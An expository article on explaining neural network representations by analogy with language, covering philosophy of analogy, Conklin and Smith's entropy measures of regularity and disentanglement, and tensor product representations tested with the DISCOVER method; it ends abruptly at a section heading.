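# Explaining Neural Representations by Analogy with Language and Symbols

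## What it means to explain vectors by comparison with language

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many additions and multiplications. Its settings, called parameters, start out arbitrary, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs are correct. While processing an input, the network stores the information it has extracted as lists of numbers. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the network uses them.

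One way to explain vectors is to compare them with a system people already understand, such as English grammar or formal logic, and work out which of its features they share. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Conklin (2025) calls this analogical interpretability, which means measuring a network's vectors for kinds of structure first defined for another system, in this case natural language.

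The need for such a method has grown with the size of the networks. Conklin recalls that a 1989 digit-recognising network had 9,760 parameters. The largest models in the thesis have 12 billion, and some other models have more than 400 billion. Nobody has useful intuitions about objects of that size, but many people have intuitions about sentences.

### One sentence, described twice

A linguist would draw the sentence *cats chase dogs* as a syntax tree. The sentence splits into a noun phrase, *cats*, and a verb phrase, *chase dogs*. The verb phrase then splits into the verb *chase* and the noun phrase *dogs*. A reader of the tree can tell who chases whom because the two nouns are in different places.

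Inside a network, the same sentence is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows a sentence's tree and a vector for it side by side. The vector begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763 and has about fifty numbers, none of which resembles a noun or a branch. Yet networks built on such vectors do very well at language, mathematics and computer code, where the position of each element matters a great deal. This puzzle draws people to the comparison with language.

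A network computes in stages called layers, and each layer calculates new vectors from those of the layer before. The vector that a network computes for an input at a given layer is its *representation* of that input. A vector of fifty numbers marks a point in a space of fifty dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. The *representation space* of a layer is the space of all the vectors it can produce, and one can measure distances and directions in that space.

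Many networks have two parts, an encoder that turns the input into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector into the output. In a very small example, McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The encoder turns the list into a single vector, E, and the decoder must produce the reversed list from E alone. All ten copies correctly reversed every list in a test set that was not used in training. E must therefore contain both the letters in the list and their positions, but this result doesn't show how E represents them.

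An even smaller code shows why it is hard to see. Suppose A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, and a pair of letters is written as two numbers in order, so that CA is [3, 1]. This code is easy to read. Now suppose we put every pair through a *linear map*, a rule that makes each new number by multiplying the old numbers by fixed weights and adding the results (most authors in this field also let it add a constant). If the map turns [x, y] into [0.5x − 1.2y + 0.3, 0.9x + 0.4y − 2], CA becomes [0.6, 1.1] and BA becomes [0.1, 0.2], and the letters are no longer easy to read from the numbers.

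But the arrangement is still there. Going from BA to CA adds [0.5, 0.9], and so does going from BB to CB. Moving the first letter one place along the alphabet always shifts the vector by the same step, whatever the second letter is. Researchers call a constant step like this a *direction* in representation space. McCoy and colleagues point out that stretching and rotating a space in this way makes it unreadable to a person, but a network can easily undo it.

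Directions can also stand for concepts. In a simple and widely used account, a representation is the sum of one vector for each concept present. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. Representations like this are difficult to analyze because an analyst can see only the sum.

Researchers have several tools for working out what a representation encodes. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a label from a representation, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The analyst has to choose the label in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions, drawn from a large set that it learns during training. The analyst then looks at which inputs activate each direction. An *intervention* is a change that the researcher makes to the representation to see whether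 the output changes as predicted. In one well-known case, researchers found a component of a model's vectors that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. A *control* is the same analysis run where the structure cannot be present, such as on an untrained network or with shuffled labels. If the analysis succeeds there too, its success on the real network is only weak evidence that the structure exists.

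### Analogy as a form of explanation

An argument from analogy compares a *source system* that people understand well with a *target* they understand less well. The two are alike in certain known respects, so a further feature of the source, or something like it, is plausibly found in the target too. A *correspondence* matches parts and relations of the source with parts and relations of the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that the other planets might be inhabited, since like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

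For the list-reversing network, the source of the analogy is a row of letters in numbered positions, and the target is the vector E. A correspondence would pair each letter in its position with a particular contribution to E. In a written list, one can replace the second letter without changing the others. If the analogy holds, this conclusion carries over, and some change to E should have exactly the same effect.

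Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, wrote the classic modern account of reasoning by analogy in the 1960s. She sorted the features of an analogy into three groups, using terms that go back to Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Mass belongs to the *positive analogy*, the features known to be shared, because both balls and molecules have it. Colour belongs to the *negative analogy*, the features known to differ, because molecules have none. The *neutral analogy* covers features not yet settled, such as whether molecules scatter off one another with the same cross-section as balls do. Researchers work on the neutral analogy because each feature in it raises a question about the target, here the gas, that they might not otherwise have asked.

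The points of comparison between the vector E and a list of letters can be roughly sorted into positive, negative and neutral. The positive point is that E, like a list, determines which letter stood where, since the decoder could not succeed otherwise. The negative point is that a list consists of separate pieces in a row, while E is one block of continuous numbers. The neutral point, which takes an experiment to settle, is whether a letter contributes to E in the same systematic way wherever it stands, or whether the network has memorised a separate pattern for every combination of letter and position.

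Hesse also distinguished two kinds of analogy. In a *material analogy*, two things have similar observable properties, as echoes and reflections do. In a *formal analogy*, they share only a pattern of abstract relations. For example, the same equation describes a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. Sentences and vectors have almost no observable properties in common, so the analogies in this field are nearly all formal.

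That need not be a weakness. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), argues that people who hear an analogy keep the relations between the objects and drop their attributes, so a good analogy does not need many shared features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but this does not support the analogy, and a square battery would not weaken it. Similarly, an atom is like the solar system because electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, and the yellowness of the sun is irrelevant.

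Some relations also matter more than others. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but when people compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over the difference in mass and not the difference in temperature. Gentner's explanation is that relative mass belongs to a connected system with distance, attraction and revolution, where a change in one requires changes in others, and temperature is outside that system. She called this preference for connected systems of relations *systematicity*. She contrasted such analogies with "mere appearance" matches, such as the likeness of a sunflower to the sun, which have very little power to explain.

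A neural network's vectors can be compared with language even though a list of fifty decimals looks nothing like a tree. A plot of vectors that happens to look like a tree gives the comparison little support unless the relations that make up the tree, such as one word modifying another or one phrase containing another, also have counterparts among the vectors.

An analogy can rest on shared relations and still give no support to its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who compared "has the same colour as", said of swans, with "is congruent with", said of line segments. Both relations have the same logical form, since each is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of one colour are commonly found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments are likely to be found in groups too, because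 the shared form has nothing to do with why swans flock.

Paul Bartha, also a philosopher, built his account of analogy around that gap. He requires a clear connection, within the source, between the features already known to be shared and the further feature that the argument carries over to the target. He also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Sentences are built from reusable parts, and this is closely connected with people's ability to understand new ones. Someone who finds reusable parts in a network's vectors and concludes that the network will cope with new sentences is assuming that the same connection holds in the network, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

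Philosophers disagree about how much an analogy can prove once it passes such tests. Hesse thought that a material analogy could confirm a hypothesis, in the sense of making it more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha holds that an analogy can justify taking a hypothesis seriously from the start, but that confirmation has to come from somewhere else. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a similar process in practice, in which an analogy produces candidate inferences that people then have to check against the facts of the target. Bartha's position seems safer for formal analogies with neural networks. It also suits this field because such checks are often possible. Although nobody could visit the planets in Reid's analogy, researchers can change a network's vectors one number at a time.

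### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a network's representations are "like language" may mean any of four things, and they need different evidence for each.

The weakest is the *heuristic claim* that the comparison suggests ideas worth trying. The only test of this claim is whether the ideas prove useful, and an analogy can guide research for years and still be wrong about the thing it describes. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as similar to tuning forks and searched the lines of atomic spectra for harmonic patterns, but quantum theory later explained the lines differently.

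A *shared-property claim* is stronger: both systems have some property that one can define and measure in each. Conklin mostly makes claims of this kind. One of his properties is regularity, or how predictably a system expresses the same thing from one occasion to the next, which applies to both English words and vectors.

The *mapping claim* is that a definite rule assigns each structure in the source a vector in the target. To test such a claim, McCoy and colleagues write a formula that builds a vector from a set of elements and their positions, then adjust its free parameters to bring its vectors as close as possible to the network's. A close fit is evidence that the rule describes the network's vectors.

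The strongest claim, the *reliance claim*, is that the network uses the structure to produce its output. The natural evidence for it is an intervention, because a description that merely happened to fit the vectors would give no reason to expect that editing the structure would change the network's behavior to match. McCoy and colleagues describe giving a network the sentence *the clever doctor helped the lawyer* and editing the representation so that *clever* moves from the position "subject adjective" to "object adjective". The network then behaves as though its input had been *the doctor helped the clever lawyer*.

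The shared-property and mapping claims can both be true when the reliance claim is false, as the two-number code for letter pairs shows. Suppose that a network encodes CA as [3, 1], and that its decoder only has to name the first letter of the pair. An analyst trains a probe that recovers the second letter every time, then writes down a formula (first letter to first number, second letter to second number) that reproduces every vector exactly. The analyst could easily conclude from these results, wrongly, that the network works with ordered pairs of letters. The decoder's output does not depend on the second number, so changing [3, 1] to [3, 2] still gives C.

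If a decoder that reverses the pair receives the same vectors, the same edit changes its answer from AC to BC. The vectors are identical in both cases, so no study of the vectors alone could distinguish the two cases.

People often make this mistake with probing. When a probe can read parts of speech from a network's vectors, it is natural to say that the network "knows" grammar, and then to assume that it uses grammar to produce its sentences. In Conklin's view, a successful probe doesn't even show how the representations are structured, only what someone can predict from them. Whether the network uses that information is a separate question.

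### Five views

Three of the views that follow rest on a comparison with language or symbols, and the other two oppose it.

- A network's representations, taken together, form a kind of language, so that measures devised for languages apply to them.
- Individual vectors contain symbol structures, with elements such as words or digits in definite positions.
- Vectors have contents that a suitably trained model can translate into ordinary sentences.
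- Networks should be described in their own terms, with concepts drawn from what they compute, because borrowed concepts will mislead.
- The structure that researchers report comes from the analyst's method, and the network may have nothing of the kind.

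## The view that a network's representations form a kind of language

Languages and neural networks are both mappings. A language maps objects, events and ideas to the words and sentences that express them, and a network maps inputs to vectors. Conklin picks language as the source system, rather than another mapping such as Morse code, because languages already do what people want networks to do. Children learn a language from a finite sample of sentences and can then understand new ones, and a network likewise has to learn from a finite set of training examples and then deal with new ones. Linguists also know a good deal about the structures that make this possible in language.

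A shared purpose doesn't guarantee a shared structure. Bartha's test for analogies requires some reason to think that the connection in the source could also hold in the target, and Conklin offers one. Many linguists and cognitive scientists now attribute much of the structure of language to general pressures on its learners and users. Learners' limited memory favours systems with few exceptions, while speakers' need to make fine distinctions favours systems with many forms. If pressures like these shape learned mappings in general, they should shape a network's mapping too. If the structure of language came mostly from an inborn faculty for grammar, there would be much less reason to expect it in a network.

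Conklin grants that human language is clearly distinct from the representations inside a model, and says that comparing other mappings to language is different from claiming that they are languages. Unlike people who work on tensor product representations, he doesn't assume that vectors contain symbols. He admits that describing language by a few general properties leaves out much of its complexity. He also notes that people learn their first language from a small fraction of the text that a large model needs.

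Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, treat the mapping from sentences to vectors as a kind of language. But their evidence consists of measurements of properties that the mapping shares with language, so it supports only the claim that the two share those properties.

### Regularity and variation in place of compositionality

Researchers who compare networks with language usually ask about *compositionality*, the property that an expression's parts and the way they combine determine its meaning. Conklin thinks this is a poor thing to measure because a system either combines meaningful parts somewhere or it doesn't. He prefers regularity and its opposite, *variation*, because both come in degrees. Variation is how much the expression of the same thing changes with context.

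In English, a dog can be a pup, a canine or a mutt, depending on who is talking and why. Speakers still combine "mutt" freely with other words, so a language can vary a great deal and remain compositional. But too much variation would make new things harder to describe. If English had one word for a dog holding a bone and an unrelated word for a dog holding a tennis ball, speakers would have no word ready for a dog holding a smartphone.

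In variation, one meaning has many forms. One form can also have many meanings, as when "bank" means both a financial institution and the side of a river. Conklin calls this *entanglement*, and its absence *disentanglement*. The same categories apply to vectors. A trained network always computes the same vector from the same input, but a word can have many vectors because its vector depends on the words around it.

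Linguists had already measured regularity in human language with *entropy*, which describes how spread out a set of outcomes is. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017) gives the example of a small language with several determiners (words like "the"), whose use has an entropy of 1.97 bits. If the class of the noun doesn't affect the choice of determiner, knowing the class still leaves 1.97 bits of uncertainty. In another version of the language, knowing the class leaves only 1 bit, so the other 0.97 bits are predictable from the class. Conklin's regularity is calculated by the same subtraction. *Meaning to Form* (2019) uses similar quantities to measure how systematically words relate to their meanings across whole vocabularies.

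### How the measures work

Conklin and his supervisor Kenny Smith studied transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. A transformer splits a sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one.

Conklin and Smith first collect the vectors for every token in every sentence of a dataset. For each dimension, they divide the range between the smallest and largest values into bins of equal width. The entropy of that dimension is −Σ p log p, where p is the fraction of vectors in a bin and the sum runs over the bins. They average the entropies of all the dimensions to get H(Y), where Y stands for all the vectors. Then they repeat the calculation using only the vectors that share a label, such as every occurrence of "dog", to get H(Y | dog). The labels can be tokens, parts of speech, or *bigrams*, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens.

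These entropies give four measures:

- Information = H(Y)
- Variation = the average over labels of H(Y | label)
- Regularity = the average over labels of H(Y) − H(Y | label)
- Disentanglement = the average over labels of JS(P, Q), where P describes how the vectors with that label are spread over the bins and Q describes all the others

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions P and Q, H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H is entropy in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap.

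Suppose eight one-dimensional vectors are sorted into four bins. The four vectors for "dog" fall in bins 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the four for "cat" fall in bins 3, 3, 4 and 4. Each bin holds a quarter of the vectors, so information is 2 bits. Each word's vectors are split evenly between two bins, so variation is 1 bit. Regularity is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The two words never share a bin, so disentanglement is also 1 bit. Half of the spread comes from the word and half from its context. Conklin and Smith divide the first three measures by the largest possible entropy, here 2 bits, so that they run from 0 to 1.

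Regularity and disentanglement always agree when there are two equally common labels, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" have two vectors each. The dog and cat vectors fall in bin 1, the bird vectors in bin 2 and the fish vectors in bin 3. Each word has one fixed bin, so regularity is as high as it can be, at 1.5 bits, even though the bins don't distinguish dogs from cats. Disentanglement is 1 for birds and fish but only 0.46 for dogs and cats.

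Conklin and Smith acknowledge that working one dimension at a time misses structure that depends on several dimensions together. Suppose half the dogs are at (1, 1) and half at (2, 2), while half the cats are at (1, 2) and half at (2, 1). In each dimension alone, both animals have the value 1 half the time, so regularity is zero, even though the two numbers together separate them perfectly. Rotating the space by 45 degrees raises regularity to 1 bit in each dimension, so the measure partly reflects the choice of axes. Conklin and Smith describe their estimate as unaffected by linear transformations, but this is true only of stretching or shifting each dimension separately.

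### When sparse data look structured

A worse problem is that arbitrary labels can score as well as meaningful ones when there are few vectors and many bins. Suppose eight vectors fall in eight different bins, so information is 3 bits, and four of the vectors are labelled "dog" and four "cat" at random. Each group has one vector in each of four bins, which is 2 bits, so regularity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Disentanglement is also 1 bit, since no bin holds more than one vector. All 35 ways to split the eight vectors into two groups of four give the same regularity and disentanglement as the tidy arrangement of dogs and cats above.

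Small samples make entropy look too low. A label with four vectors cannot have an estimated entropy above 2 bits, even if a larger sample of its vectors would be more spread out. Subtracting this underestimate from H(Y) makes regularity too high.

Conklin and Smith apply the standard Miller–Madow correction, which adds (number of occupied bins − 1) ÷ (2 × number of vectors) × 1.44 bits to each entropy estimate. This works well when the vectors greatly outnumber the bins. In the example, however, it raises the overall entropy from 3 to 3.63 bits and the entropy of each label from 2 to 2.54, so the spurious regularity rises slightly, to 1.09 bits. The tidy arrangement also comes out at 1.09 bits, so the measure still does not distinguish the two cases.

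The correction counts only the bins a label already occupies, so it can't estimate how many more the label would reach with more data. A label that occurs once has an entropy of zero, and the correction adds nothing, so the label looks perfectly regular. Conklin and Smith's regularity is also an unweighted average over labels, so a bigram that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ten thousand times. Shuffling the labels and measuring again would show how much of a score comes from sparse data, but their paper doesn't report this control.

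### Two phases of training

Conklin and Smith trained small transformers, each with a two-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder, on two tasks that involve translating sentences into formal expressions. In SLOG, the network translates a sentence into a logical formula. In CFQ, which has about 100,000 training examples, it translates a question about films into a database query. Each dataset has a hard test set generated by the same grammar as the training data but deliberately different from it, for example by placing familiar words in new contexts. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, and Conklin and Smith measured ten training runs of each size.

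At the end of training, the middle-sized networks had these scores, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Label | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOG | Part of speech | 0.920 | 0.036 | 0.148 |
| SLOG | Token | 0.850 | 0.107 | 0.353 |
| SLOG | Bigram | 0.754 | 0.097 | 0.373 |
| CFQ | Part of speech | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| CFQ | Token | 0.900 | 0.053 | 0.196 |
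| CFQ | Bigram | 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.241 |

Information was 0.957 on SLOG and 0.953 on CFQ. The bigram regularities seem to measure only what the bigram adds to the token. On SLOG, 0.957 − 0.754 is 0.203, and subtracting the 0.107 due to the token leaves 0.096, almost exactly the figure in the table.

The regularities are low. On CFQ, knowing which token a vector stands for removes only about 6 percent of the entropy in an average dimension. The vectors may still identify the token, because small amounts of information in 128 dimensions can add up. If the dimensions were independent, a regularity of 0.053 in each would equal almost seven perfectly regular dimensions. Conklin and Smith do not measure a human language on the same scale, so their figures can't show whether the networks are more or less regular than English.

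In the first phase of training, which lasted about 1,000 steps on CFQ, the networks learned the training data almost perfectly. Token and part-of-speech regularity rose, and different tokens moved into more distinct regions. Across 100 runs on SLOG, networks with lower error during this phase also tended to be more disentangled, with correlations as strong as −0.71 for parts of speech and −0.58 for tokens.

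In the much longer second phase, the vectors became more compressed, token regularity fell and bigram regularity rose, so the vectors depended less on the word alone and more on the word in its context. Accuracy on the hard test set did not begin to improve until about 10,000 steps after the networks had mastered the training data. Conklin and Smith think that the vectors were becoming robust to noise, because late training updates behave like small random pushes, but they did not test this by adding noise. Sparse data could inflate the bigram scores, since a pair of words is always rarer than either word alone, but it is less likely to explain the rise and fall during training, because the number of vectors per label stays the same throughout.

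Conklin and Smith also asked which networks generalise best. Among ten runs of the middle-sized network on CFQ, those with higher bigram disentanglement did better on the hard test set (a correlation of 0.65, p = 0.04), and so did those with higher bigram regularity (0.61, p = 0.06). These correlations make sense, because the test puts known words in new contexts, and a network that keeps contexts apart should do better. But there were only ten runs, and Conklin and Smith highlight the measures with the clearest effects, which makes a chance result more likely. Average accuracy on this test set was also only 7.6 percent, so nearly all the networks being compared failed.

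### From bins to large language models

Binning takes too much memory for large models. With 50 bins per dimension, it needs about 50 times as much memory as the vectors themselves. For his thesis, Conklin developed another estimator, *soft entropy*. It first scales every vector to length 1, so that they all lie on the surface of a sphere, and then scatters reference points at random over it. For each vector, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the points, with most of the weight on those nearest in direction. Averaging these weights over all the vectors gives one distribution, and soft entropy is the entropy of that distribution.

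This method works on all the dimensions at once, so it can separate the dogs and cats that binning confused. However, it ignores the length of the vectors, which may carry information. Conklin tested it on samples from 1,000 random normal distributions whose entropy he could calculate exactly, in up to 256 dimensions. It had a smaller error than binning. Clustering was slightly more accurate in high dimensions but much slower. As Conklin says, the vectors in a real network probably have a more complicated distribution than the ones he tested.

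He then applied soft entropy to BERT, an early language model from Google, using five training runs of 2 million steps each. As in the small transformers, vectors first aligned with tokens, in the first 100,000 steps, and then increasingly reflected context. The vectors showed no overall compression later, which Conklin suggests may be because BERT had too little training. Among models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones were less regular with respect to words but more regular with respect to context. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting point, structure at the end of general training correlated with scores on a set of language tasks after further training.

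In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used the same estimator on newer models but compared training to lossy compression instead, as in an MP3 file, which saves space by discarding sounds that people can't hear. They measure how much information a vector carries about the text before it (complexity) and the text after it (expressivity). A perfectly compressed model would keep only what helps predict the following text, so its ratio of expressivity to complexity would be 1.

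In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, both quantities grew at first, then the model discarded information about the input and moved closer to the ideal ratio. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but the 1-billion-parameter version never compressed properly. Across 47 models from six families, this ratio was correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (0.52), while expressivity alone was not (0.08). Performance was more strongly correlated with how well the vectors distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected (0.76). Conklin and colleagues note that this may be partly because the preferred answers were often the correct ones. Models in the same family also share data and training methods, so the results from the 47 models are not fully independent.

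*Learning is Forgetting* also partly addresses the problem of sparse data by weighting each label by how often it occurs. Conklin and colleagues point out that a plain average over labels is not true mutual information, the standard measure of how much information two variables share. This point also applies to the 2024 regularity measure. The two phases appeared with either kind of average, which is reassuring. Sequences of four tokens were still too rare to measure well, and some models appeared to exceed the theoretical limit on compression.

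### What the comparison with language adds

The formulas are not specific to language. Regularity is an average of differences in entropy, and one could calculate it for genes or telephone signals. *Learning is Forgetting* shows that the research can continue on much larger models with hardly any reference to human language as an example of good structure. Its labels are tokens and sequences of tokens because the models process text.

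The best case for the comparison comes from an earlier study by Conklin and Smith, included in Conklin's thesis, on *emergent communication*, in which networks invent a code to communicate with one another. One network, the sender, receives a meaning such as "Ollie loves Osgood" and produces a string of letters. Another, the receiver, has to work out the meaning from the string. In earlier experiments, such pairs could communicate thousands of meanings that were not in their training data, but their codes scored low on measures of compositionality. Some researchers concluded that networks can generalise without compositionality.

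Conklin and Smith examined what gives a language a high score on those measures. *Topographic similarity* checks whether similar meanings have similar strings. *Positional disentanglement* checks whether each position in a string always expresses the same role, such as the subject. *Residual entropy* checks whether part of a string always stands for the same thing. All three give lower scores for variation that is normal in human languages. Synonyms and free word order give similar meanings dissimilar strings, and the English word "went" expresses both an action and a tense in one form. Such variation would lower English's scores, although English is generally considered compositional.

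They therefore measured variation directly. They measured synonymy, for example, by dividing the entropy of the letters that can express one element in a given position by the entropy of 26 equally likely letters. If A and B are equally likely to stand for Ollie, the result is 1 ÷ 4.7, or about 0.21. Their senders used strings of up to six letters to express 15,625 possible meanings, each combining one of 25 subjects, one of 25 verbs and one of 25 objects.

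The networks correctly communicated about 97.5 percent of new meanings of the same kind as those in training, and between 73 and 82 percent of a harder set. Their codes had an average variation between 0.50 and 0.69, on a scale where a perfectly regular code scored 0.03 and a random one 0.99. On positional disentanglement, their codes scored at most 0.24, while the regular code scored 1. More regular codes generalised better early in training, but this relationship faded once the codes were regular enough for the task.

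Entropy measures how much a code varies, but it can't show whether the variation is a defect. Linguistics gave Conklin and Smith a reason to doubt the earlier conclusion, because human languages vary and still generalise.

Their own conclusion that the codes are compositional has a weakness, because they treat success on new meanings as the sign of compositionality and so can't use compositionality to explain that success. They do have a little independent evidence, since even in the small-network run with the freest word order, verbs tended to come at the start of the string, subjects in the middle and objects at the end.

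The comparison also led to the prediction that smaller networks would produce more regular codes, just as people with limited memory tend to make a language more regular as they learn it because they can't retain many rare forms. Conklin and Smith found this pattern in networks with hidden layers of 250, 500 and 800 units. All four of their measures of variation rose with size, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.69. This is a success for the analogy, though a theory of compression would probably predict it too, since a smaller network has less room for alternative forms.

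The prediction was less accurate for vectors inside networks. Smaller models were more regular with respect to words, as expected, but larger ones were more regular with respect to context. Conklin concludes that reduced capacity almost always has a regularising effect "of some kind", but this claim is hard to refute unless one specifies the kind in advance.

The larger transformers on SLOG and CFQ also compressed each dimension more than the smaller ones, the opposite of what human learning had suggested. Conklin and Smith explain this by comparing the vectors to Morse code. A code with only two symbols needs longer strings, at least five symbols to distinguish 26 letters, but each symbol is easier to recognise on a noisy line. A larger network has more dimensions, so it can use longer strings with fewer values in each position. This explanation may well be right, but they offered it after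 seeing the result, and it relies more on coding theory than on anything particular to human language.

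## The view that vectors contain symbol structures

Conklin's measures describe large sets of vectors and cannot show whether any one vector has parts. Other researchers claim that a single vector can contain a whole symbol structure, such as a sentence with each word in its place.

This would be impossible if a sentence's vector were simply the sum of its words' vectors. Suppose *cats* is [1, 2], *chase* is [0, 5] and *dogs* is [3, 1]. Then *cats chase dogs* is [4, 8], and so is *dogs chase cats*, because order makes no difference to a sum. The same problem affects 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". A network, whether a brain or a computer program, has to tie each element to its position, which cognitive scientists call the *binding problem*.

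One solution is to have separate vectors for *cats* as a subject and *cats* as an object. But a network with 10,000 words and 50 grammatical positions would then need 500,000 vectors. It would also have to learn each one separately, so what it learned about *cats* as a subject would not help with *cats* as an object.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of problem to challenge neural networks as models of the mind. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to thoughts having parts that people can rearrange. A network without such parts might learn one sentence and not the other. In their view, giving the network these parts would just make it another way of building a symbol system.

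The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered with a method for encoding parts and their positions in a vector, which he set out in full in 1990. He offered it as a way to design networks, but he also thought networks might one day learn such representations by themselves. In a passage that McCoy and colleagues quote, he wrote that even then "we will still need to explain how the representation is done."

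### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's method treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, each in a *role*. In *cats chase dogs*, the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator. Every filler and every role has a vector.

The *tensor product* of a filler and a role, written f ⊗ r, is a table of every number in the filler's vector multiplied by every number in the role's vector. If the filler is [1, 2] and the role is [3, 1], the top row of the table is 3, 1 and the bottom row is 6, 2. A *tensor product representation* (TPR) is the sum of these tables for all the pairs in the structure. McCoy and colleagues also put the sum through a linear map, so the full formula is

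W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where the sum runs over all the filler–role pairs, W is a grid of weights and b is a constant vector. The map turns the table into a vector of the right length. It also allows for networks that have the same arrangement as the TPR but in a stretched or rotated form.

The earlier code for pairs of letters, in which A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, is a simple TPR whose role vectors are [1, 0] for the first position and [0, 1] for the second. In CA, the C contributes 3 × [1, 0] = [3, 0] and the A contributes 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1], which add up to [3, 1]. AC comes to [1, 3], so the two orders have different codes.

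Next, let W be [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and let b be zero. The first new number is twice the first old number plus the second, and the second new number is the sum of the two. CA becomes [7, 4]. Undoing W recovers the letters, since 7 − 4 = 3, which is C, and 2 × 4 − 7 = 1, which is A. Adding [1, 1] changes the second letter from A to B and gives [8, 5], the code for CB.

Roles don't have to be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they were (1, 0) and (1, 1), CA would be [4, 1] before the map. Subtracting the second number from the first would give 3, the first letter, and the second number alone would give 1, the second letter. This kind of reading, called *unbinding*, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and it can still be quite accurate when one is.

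A TPR for lists of up to six letters needs 32 vectors, made up of 26 filler vectors for the letters and six vectors for the positions, while using a separate vector for every combination of letter and position would take 156. More importantly, a letter has the same filler vector in every position.

TPRs belong to a family of methods called *vector symbolic architectures*, which all combine fillers with roles by some kind of multiplication and then add up the results. Many of these methods keep the vectors short by compressing the table. In *holographic reduced representations*, for example, the filler [1, 2] and the role [3, 1] combine into [5, 7]. The 5 is the sum of the 3 and the 2 in the table above, and the 7 is the sum of the 1 and the 6. W can add cells in this way, so this method is a special case of the formula. McCoy and colleagues report that all the other major methods in the family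 are special cases too.

### Testing a network for symbol structure

The formula shows how a vector could contain a structure. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary networks learn to use TPRs without being designed to. They call their method DISCOVER (dissecting compositionality in vector representations).

The researcher first chooses a *role scheme*, which is a hypothesis about the positions that the network distinguishes. For lists of letters such as Q M Z C, they tried five:

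- Left-to-right: Q is first.
- Right-to-left: Q is fourth from the end.
- Bidirectional: Q is both first from the left and fourth from the right.
- Wickelroles, an older idea from psychology: each letter's role is the pair of letters on either side of it, so M is "between Q and Z".
- Bag of words: every letter has the same role, so order is lost.

Next, the researcher fits a TPR to the network's vectors by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. The researcher then replaces the real vectors with the fitted ones and runs the network's own decoder on them without retraining it. *Approximation accuracy* is the proportion of test examples for which the decoder still produces the whole correct answer.

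A TPR is fairly rigid once the role scheme is fixed, which counters some critics' argument that a flexible enough map will fit anything. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. The vectors in an ordinary network need not satisfy that equation.

The method is older than its name. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, first used it on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. The networks copied, reversed, interleaved or sorted lists of up to six digits. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. These were the approximation accuracies:

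| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The networks seem to encode the positions that their task requires. A network that reverses a list outputs the last digit first, so positions counted from the end fit it well. A network that sorts digits can ignore their original order, and a bag of words fits it almost as well as anything else.

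None of the role schemes gave a good approximation of the networks whose decoder worked in both directions at once. Those networks were also worse at copying, with an accuracy of 0.83, so perhaps they had no reliable way to represent order, or perhaps they used a scheme that nobody tried. Mixing different encoders and decoders showed that the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did.

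The same paper examined four networks that turn real English sentences into vectors. On most tests, a bag of words approximated them about as well as any structured scheme, and one of the four did not fit any scheme well. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training tasks depended too little on word order for the networks to learn it reliably.

### More kinds of network

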